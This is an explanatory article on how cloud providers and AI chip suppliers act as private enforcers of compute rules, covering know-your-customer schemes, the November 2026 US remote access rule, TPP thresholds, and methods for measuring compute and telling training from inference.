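# Cloud providers and chip suppliers as private enforcers of AI compute rules

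## What does it mean for a supplier to enforce an AI compute rule?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A compute rule is any law, licence condition or agreement that limits who may use AI compute, how much of it, or for what. Governments write most of these rules, but private companies own most of the chips, so much of the enforcement falls to suppliers, the companies that sell AI chips or rent them out. A supplier checks who its customers are, and it can refuse to sell to a customer or suspend one that breaks the rule. The United States recently greatly expanded this method with a rule on remote access to AI chips, in force since 19 November 2026 according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Supporters consider this a practical way to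 share enforcement among many companies, while critics object that it lets companies impose penalties without a hearing.

### How developers get compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the simple arithmetic that AI models repeat an enormous number of times in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). *Governing Through the Cloud* defines a cluster as a group of linked computers that can work together, and a data centre as the facility that hosts clusters and keeps them running.

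Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group, divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". By January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

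A developer can rent compute, buy chips, or own whole data centres. Renting is common even among the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and about 1.2 million for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips owned by their parent companies. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI, has its own data centres and now rents some of their capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

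The companies that rent out compute fall into two groups. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, although Meta has had no cloud business. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Built In's *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* counts more than 100 of them worldwide, many of which have mined cryptocurrency. Nvidia sells them chips and also invests in them, as Verdict notes. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so a single developer may depend on two cloud companies and a chipmaker.

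These arrangements matter for enforcement because they determine which company can deny a customer compute. A cloud provider can withdraw a service the customer is already using. A chipmaker can refuse future orders but has less control over chips it has already delivered. A developer that runs its own data centres has no outside cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this case too, so that large technology companies cannot avoid them by describing their usage as internal.

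### Why the rules attach to chips

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains why governments can restrict chips more easily than data or algorithms, the other inputs to an AI model. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a seller can keep from a particular buyer, whereas a dataset or an algorithm costs almost nothing to copy. Governments can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies design or manufacture the advanced ones, so governments have few to monitor.

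A cloud provider would notice a training run large enough to reach the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a single run, which Heim and colleagues estimated would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days.

Compute thresholds work less well for dangerous models that take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss a dangerous model trained with the same amount of compute, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover a great many harmless models.

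Chips are also much easier to find than the people using them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Counting chips would not have revealed it, since the chips had not gone to the university. AWS was the company best placed to know who was using them, which is the basic reason for bringing suppliers into enforcement.

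### The supplier as a regulatory intermediary

Governments have long relied on private companies in this way. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and colleagues, 2017) describes regulation as a relation between three parties: a regulator, a target whose conduct the regulator wants to control, and an intermediary between them. Airlines, for example, verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding where the law requires it. Banks do much the same for financial transactions, under international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

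Banks use "know-your-customer" (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run such checks. A year later, Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal into four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the customer's models and data from theft and its own infrastructure from attack. As a *record keeper*, it keeps data on who used how much compute, much of it already collected for billing. As a *verifier*, it checks the customer's identity, whether a job matches the customer's description, and how much compute the job used. As an *enforcer*, it restricts or withdraws compute. The paper is more cautious about this last role than about the other three, and says that providers might take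 it on "in some cases". It treats reporting to the government as a separate matter, since a provider can keep records for years without sending them to anyone.

Some intermediaries have more leverage than others. *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), by the law professor Rory Van Loo, studies how US agencies make large companies police other businesses, and contrasts those companies with auditors. An auditor's main sanction is to withhold its signature, and the client can respond by hiring another auditor. The large companies are usually customers of the businesses they police, or at least crucial partners, and their sanction is to stop doing business, which can ruin the other side. Compute suppliers fall between the two. Like an auditor, a cloud provider earns money from the party it is supposed to check, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. But a developer that needs tens of thousands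 of chips cannot easily find them elsewhere, so the threat to stop supplying them is serious.

### Four steps of enforcement

Enforcement can be split into four steps. Someone must detect a possible breach, and someone must decide that it is one. Someone then cuts the customer off by suspending or ending its service or refusing to sell to it. If the customer objects, someone may review the decision.

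Detecting a possible breach is different from deciding whether it is one, as the Shenzhen case shows. The journalists established what had happened, but not whether it broke a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the law on remote access before November 2026 as unsettled. A cloud provider that had spotted the university in its records would still have had to work out whether the access broke any rule.

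The four roles cover only part of this sequence. Record keeping and verification serve detection, and the enforcer role covers the cut-off. Security is outside the sequence because its main purpose is to protect the customer. No role covers the decision or the review. Heim and colleagues recognise this gap and call for formal rules on when developers may have compute at a given scale and for a clear division of authority between government and industry. They also suggest that a licensing scheme should include an appeal process. They insist on keeping verification separate from enforcement. A provider may cut off a customer because of information from the police, without having found anything itself, and it may need to report a breach it does find to the regulator without cutting the customer off.

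In US air travel, the steps of enforcement are split between airlines and a government agency. Airlines used to compare passengers' names with government watch lists themselves. The Transportation Security Administration took over that work under the Secure Flight programme, as its final rule set out (TSA 2008). The airline now sends in the passenger's details and, under the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, must not issue a boarding pass until the agency returns the result. Counsel Stack's *Secure Flight Program* lists a redress process among the regulation's sections. The airline still turns the passenger away at the desk, but the agency judges whether the name is a match.

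A compute supplier may have as small a part as that, or it may carry out the whole sequence:

| Step | Airline under Secure Flight | Cloud provider carrying out a government order | Cloud provider applying its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Government agency | Government, often with the provider's records | Provider |
| Decide | Government agency | Government | Provider |
| Cut off | Airline | Provider | Provider |
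| Review | Redress process under the regulation | Depends on the law behind the order | Provider, unless the contract or a court gives the customer more |

Proposals for compute rules often fall between the last two columns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all usage, report suspicious activity and deny compute above a set threshold to anyone whose identity they have not verified. Regulators would inspect the providers' records. These inspections are a check on the supplier, but they are more likely to expose a provider that served a customer it should have refused than to help a customer who was wrongly refused.

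### Three sources of a cut-off

The customer's service stops or their order does not go through, whether the supplier is acting on a legal duty, a government request without legal force, or its own policy.

A legal duty may come from a regulation, the conditions of a licence, or a notice to a single company. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, includes the condition that the company receiving the chips run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the remote access rule, BIS can require a licence by informing a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk. Such a notice binds the company that receives it, even though it may look like a request.

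A true request leaves the supplier formally free to refuse. An official might share a suspicion about a customer and suggest that the supplier stop serving that customer. Van Loo found that agencies use guidance documents, as well as rules and court orders, to get companies to police others. Advice can be hard to distinguish from instruction when the adviser also regulates the company. A chipmaker that needs export licences from BIS has an obvious reason to follow its suggestions. Of the three sources, a request is the hardest for the customer to trace, because there may be no public document.

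Suppliers can also enforce rules of their own. A cloud provider's terms of service already set out what customers may do. Heim and colleagues suggest adding conditions on AI safety, which the provider could enforce without waiting for legislation.

Even when a cut-off stems from a law, the decision can still fall to a company. The remote access rule is law, but it leaves a good deal to companies' judgement. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The exporter must decide how much information is enough, and bears the risk of getting it wrong.

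### Practical decentralisation, or coercion without due process

The practical case for supplier enforcement begins with the fact that suppliers already hold the billing and usage records and control access to the machines. Each provider typically serves several AI developers, and there are far fewer such providers than banks, so a regulator can reach a whole industry through a small number of companies. Heim and colleagues add that cloud access is a more precise instrument than a ban on chip exports, since a provider can limit or restore it for one customer at a time. On this view, power is also more dispersed than it would be if a single agency controlled access, because a developer that one supplier turns away may find another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a provider able to enforce export controls could also use that ability for purposes other than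 the state's, such as supplying the monitoring and graduated sanctions that a shared pool of public compute would need. Few supporters think suppliers alone are enough. *Beyond Training* (2026), reviewing the literature, judges governance through intermediaries "necessary but insufficient", partly because capable models that anyone can download do not depend on a handful of cloud providers.

The case against private enforcement starts with the severity of the penalty, since a developer without compute can neither train a model nor serve its users. Due process means that someone facing a penalty gets notice, reasons, a chance to answer and a neutral review, but a private supplier may owe its customer none of these unless the contract promises them. Van Loo, who declined to endorse or condemn the practice, warned that poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority",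 with little public consultation and little prospect that a court would overturn the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other risks: capture of the regulator by established AI companies, suppression of academic and open-source research, and abuse by authoritarian governments. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, objects to the monitoring that precedes any penalty, arguing that it raises constitutional problems in the United States once it requires access to users' encrypted data.

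The two camps overlap. Lennart Heim is first author of both the paper that proposes the enforcer role and the article that warns that compute governance can help the powerful keep their power. The article recommends safeguards such as judicial review.

Much of the dispute depends on which of the four steps the supplier performs. If an agency detects the breach, decides the case and hears the appeal, the supplier is in the airline's position. The customer's protections are only as good as the agency's procedures, and very little has been decentralised. If the supplier detects the breach and decides the case itself, enforcement is in private hands, and the customer has only the protections that the company chooses to offer. It is hard for one scheme to provide both the full benefit of decentralisation and full due process unless someone outside the supplier reviews its decisions.

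## What does the law now require of suppliers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is now the main US law on what suppliers of AI compute must do. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will rent out compute above a high threshold to companies from China or certain other countries. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers. A supplier that finds a restricted customer must get a licence, keep the customer's compute below the threshold or turn the customer away.

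The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency takes comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

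### How renting became a way around the chip controls

BIS administers US export controls on chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country. For several years they have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, or to a company in any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) is in China.

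A 2023 rule restricted chips going to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but it did not specify whether this included chips that served a Chinese customer remotely. As a result, according to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as companies built data centres there to supply compute to China. The commentary adds that some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, though there was little reason to smuggle them while renting appeared lawful.

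In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready. An article on the legal news site Mondaq explains that the rule had moved the older licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended that requirement too. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia still needed a licence to receive the chips, according to another article, Mondaq (2026). The guidance did not settle the question for companies that rented chips rather than buying them.

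In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on some chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for these chips, and now decides case by case. According to the summary in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that making them for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The rule also requires the final recipient, which may itself be a Chinese cloud provider, to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks against unauthorised remote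 use.

### When a supplier needs a licence

The November rule adds a new section, 744.24, to the EAR. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States and covers the most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

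The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond a data centre's direct customers. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, a supplier may need a licence when the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or helps train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model under contract for a company in Shanghai. A supplier that knows of the contract needs a licence to send the data centre more chips. The phrase about providing models is broader and could arguably cover a developer that trains a model for general sale and happens to have one Chinese customer. A chip seller would probably struggle to find that out.

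Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion, in which goods reach a forbidden user indirectly, even though the chips themselves stay where they are.

The one exception is that a supplier needs no licence if the data centre provides compute only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content, such as online shops and social media companies use. Software that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. The supplier must still send BIS a report identifying the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. Katten also warns that the rule conflicts with its own preamble, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. If the preamble is right, the exception would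 help these operators very little.

BIS will review licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting them, which is more generous than the presumption of denial that still applies to most direct sales to D:5 countries. But the rule does not specify what BIS will consider, so a supplier cannot tell a customer in advance how likely BIS is to grant a licence.

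### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100 the result is 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s are just enough to exceed the threshold. BIS has not translated the figure into hardware, but the commentary in the National Law Review offers estimates:

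| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of about 758 H100s is small by leading developers' standards. Using Heim and colleagues' figures of 60,000 H100s for 90 days, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H100s more than 19 years. In one year they would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive each year without a licence, which was 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. A low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to limit both training and running models, and BIS gives both as reasons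 for the rule.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by placing 400 of a customer's H100s in one building and 400 in another if the two work as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. But a customer that rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected companies appears to stay below the threshold at both.

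How to count several restricted customers at one data centre is less clear, because BIS's own summary refers both to compute for "companies" and to compute for "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if their compute is added together, but none would come close if each is counted separately. A careful operator will probably use the combined total until BIS says otherwise. TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so on its face the threshold treats 800 H100s rented for a weekend the same as 800 rented for a year.

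### What a supplier must find out

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A note to section 744.24 also describes the evidence an exporter should have if it wants to show that it did not know.

The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre does not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

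The exporter thus has to check for any ownership or control, whereas the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese investor might not trigger the licence requirement, but the checks should still reveal the investor. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight thinks the note may in effect widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

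Under the presumption of knowledge, a supplier is in the same position whether a data centre operator withholds information because of a confidentiality clause or to hide a Chinese military customer. In either case the supplier has to dispel the suspicion, and the easiest way to avoid the risk is to sell the chips to somebody else.

Data centres will pass these questions on to their customers, and may also need answers about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Katten recommends new contract terms that prohibit restricted use and resale and let the data centre audit the customer, suspend its service and terminate the contract. These terms, written to satisfy BIS, allow a data centre to cut off compute to a customer that has never dealt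 with the agency.

When a supplier ships covered chips that need no licence, it must also warn the recipient in writing that a later switch to restricted use will require one. Foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content often fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* provisions, but suppliers cannot rely on those provisions if they know that the chips inside them will end up in a restricted use.

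BIS can also send a single company a letter under the rule's "is informed" provision, after which the company can no longer argue that it did not know. WilmerHale notes that BIS can do the same publicly by amending the regulations. A letter is faster and more discreet, and it goes to the supplier whose sales it restricts, not to the customer who would have received the chips.

### Data centres that already have the chips

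Many of the relevant chips left the United States long ago, so a rule on new shipments alone would have missed them. BIS therefore treats a change of use as an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and now rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS considers that a transfer, although no chip has moved. The owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception here for foreign data centres run by American companies.

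Data centres that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue doing so. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that regularly buys new AI chips. BIS says it may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on its Entity List, a blacklist for US exports, or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

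The operator has to obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it, and it cannot control how quickly BIS works. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* lists as an open question what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the period ends. A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing power that puts an existing service under the deadline, although BIS seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

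An operator without a licence in February 2027 will therefore have to choose between keeping a customer and keeping its future supply of chips. Most will presumably suspend the customer, or at least reduce the customer's compute below the threshold, even though BIS will not have ordered them to.

### Which countries need new licences?

The rule also requires a licence for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses them. These are the five countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Their addition raises the number of countries with a licence requirement of this kind from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

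A supplier needs no licence to ship to the five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but it must report such shipments to BIS every month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to license the shipment, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Both would still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

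The United Arab Emirates does not belong on the list of new countries, though law firms disagree about this and Holland & Knight presents the UAE requirement as new. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 10 July 2026, shows that BIS already required licences for advanced chips going there. The rule moved the country into a more favoured group for many other goods but kept the licence requirement for chips, with exemptions for UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies. The list includes certain American AI companies and two from the UAE. Those two must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

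Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* confirms that under the November rule most shipments to the UAE still need a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, and that approved recipients still need none. The disagreement probably arose because the rule replaced a worldwide licence requirement with requirements for particular destinations, which makes the UAE's look new when only those for the other five countries are. An approved recipient in the UAE must still comply with the remote access control if it rents compute to Chinese companies.

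### Data centres in the United States and Europe

The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a *foreign* country. A chip in Virginia has not left the United States, so the rule does not stop its owner from renting it to a Chinese company, as the commentary in the National Law Review observes. The new control would affect Shenzhen University's use of Nvidia chips through AWS only if the machines were abroad and numerous enough to exceed the threshold. This is a large gap in a rule meant to keep compute from Chinese developers, although US authorities can easily take action against American providers.

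The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, has no comparable duty for cloud providers. Its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the training of a single general-purpose model, and the resulting duties fall on the model's developer. The Act does not require a company that only rents out chips to check its customers' identities or cut anyone off. European data centres do still have to deal with the American rule. Katten writes that they can keep buying and using US chips for ordinary customers, but that a large dedicated cluster, an opaque reseller or an affiliate under Chinese control could trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country.

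### Was renting already illegal, and can BIS forbid it?

BIS claims that part of what the new rule forbids was already illegal under the 2023 rule, which covers chips exported "for an entity" that comes from China or another D:5 country. BIS now says this phrase always covered data centres where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, defined as using more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves.

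The two tests apply to different data centres. A data centre with 200 H100s that rents 120 of them to a Chinese company is far below the new threshold, but the customer uses 60% of the compute, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence from the start. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to the same company is well above the new threshold, but the customer uses only 10% of the compute, so the older rule does not apply.

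Many companies had good reason to think otherwise. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and in 2025 it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited renting to China, according to the National Law Review commentary. The commentary calls the new position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as "contestable". Operators that report themselves accept a reading of the law that a court might reject, but those that stay silent risk a heavier penalty if BIS is right. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

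BIS may also lack the power to issue parts of the new rule. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of *items*. Requiring a licence to ship a chip to a particular kind of user is a familiar use of that power. The rule is harder to justify when a foreign data centre takes on a new customer for chips it has owned for years. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears in that case to be regulating a service provided by companies outside the United States. BIS answers that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is itself a transfer of the item. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, since the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner.

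BIS's critics can point out that the agency itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change. Supporters of the rule could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. That Congress was nearing its end, and any bill it did not pass would have to start again in the next one.

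## What can a cloud provider see, and how does it cut a customer off?

A cloud provider can see who pays for its chips, how many that customer rents and for how long. It can usually tell from technical readings whether the chips are training a model or running one. It normally cannot see the customer's code or data, so it does not know what the model is for or how capable it is. Cutting a customer off is much easier than deciding whether to do so, because the provider controls the machines and can block access at any time.

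### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* was the first full proposal for KYC checks on compute. Microsoft had already suggested the idea, and Egan and Heim worked out what a provider would have to do. Their scheme covers only customers whose total use passes a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Above that threshold, a provider would have to establish who the customer is, who owns it and broadly what it wants the compute for. The provider would also keep records, watch for changes in use and tell the government about customers that fit an official high-risk profile.

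Egan and Heim want to regulate the cloud mainly because a provider can withdraw rented compute at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after selling it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS (Heim and Egan, 2023), contrasts an exporter, which controls little beyond a chip's first destination, with a cloud provider, which can keep checking who the user is and how much compute they consume.

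Because cloud access is easy to withdraw, the two authors advised the US government against a general ban on Chinese customers. They proposed barring only companies on BIS's Entity List from compute above the threshold, and extending the ban if the next generation of models proved dangerous. The remote access rule goes further, since above its own threshold it applies to every company headquartered in China.

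One weakness in the argument for waiting is that a provider can cut off further compute but cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. The government would have to recognise the danger before the customer had finished training and downloading the model.

A KYC scheme also depends on providers carrying out the checks. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should impose substantial penalties on providers that deliberately neglect the checks, and suggest paying employees who report violations.

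### Identity, ownership and purpose

Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details, tax identifiers and login IP addresses. Heim and colleagues, who looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers, warn that customers can fake much of this. Egan and Heim would therefore also require proof of incorporation, a registered office and a list of directors, which the provider would check against government registries. Large customers are easier to check because they cannot just sign up online. In 2023, renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, according to Heim and Egan.

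Billing records show who pays, but the payer may be a shell company. Egan and Heim would ask for the name, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, meaning a person who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The remote access rule sets no minimum stake, so a provider that used the 25% test could miss a Chinese shareholder with 10%, whom BIS would expect it to find. In difficult cases, banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on a customer and its owners. Cloud providers could afford to do the same for the few customers that rent very large amounts of compute.

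Egan and Heim also list warning signs, such as unclear funding, logins from a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. None of these is strong evidence alone. For example, an engineer visiting her parents in Shanghai may well log in from China.

The provider can ask what the customer wants the compute for, but the answer is hard to check. The order sometimes gives a clue, because large-scale training requires thousands of chips joined by very fast links, and a customer that plans only to run an existing model has little need for them. To learn much more, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data. Providers promise not to do this without permission unless the law compels them or they have to do it to keep the machines working.

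This makes parts of the remote access rule harder to apply. The rule exempts software that ranks videos but not software that generates them, and the two may look much alike from outside. A provider also cannot see from its machines that a French customer is training a model for a client in Shanghai. In both cases, the provider relies on contracts and the customer's word.

### Counting the compute

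Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's chips have performed. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because the chips spend time waiting for data.

Heim and Egan apply this method to a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. They assume 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is:

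48,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵

This is almost exactly 10²⁶. At $5 per chip-hour, the price they assume, the run would cost about $350 million.

Heim and colleagues' larger estimate for the same threshold, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, actually comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. On Heim and Egan's figures, 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold, would take a little over 10 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, not 19.

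The provider knows the number of chips and the rental time from its bills, and the peak speed from the chip's specifications. Only utilisation is uncertain. If the provider assumes 100%, it gets an upper limit on the compute used, which in this example is two and a half times the true figure. For a better estimate, it can read counters on the chips, or measure the traffic between them or their power draw. Power draw is only a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

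Even a perfect total does not show how the customer divided the compute among jobs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run, so a customer may use more than 10²⁶ operations in total without any single run coming close. A total below the threshold does prove that the customer has not completed an above-threshold run on that provider's machines. A provider can therefore use compute accounting to clear most customers with near certainty, but not to show that any of the rest broke a rule.

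Since use accumulates over time, Egan and Heim propose warning customers when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches 100% without having passed the KYC checks would lose access. The remote access rule is simpler to apply because its threshold doesn't depend on running time, so a provider can check it from the order before the customer runs anything.

### Telling training from inference

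*Inference* means running a trained model. Data passes through the model once, in a forward pass, to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then makes those changes.

At large scale, training a model and serving it to users produce different patterns of activity on a cluster. During training, thousands of chips exchange data with one another in regular bursts, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. A cluster that serves users sends a steady stream of short replies to many internet addresses and is often quieter at night. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and found that the providers often already collect this kind of information to make their services run better.

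Several studies from 2026 test how well software can tell training from other work without reading code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

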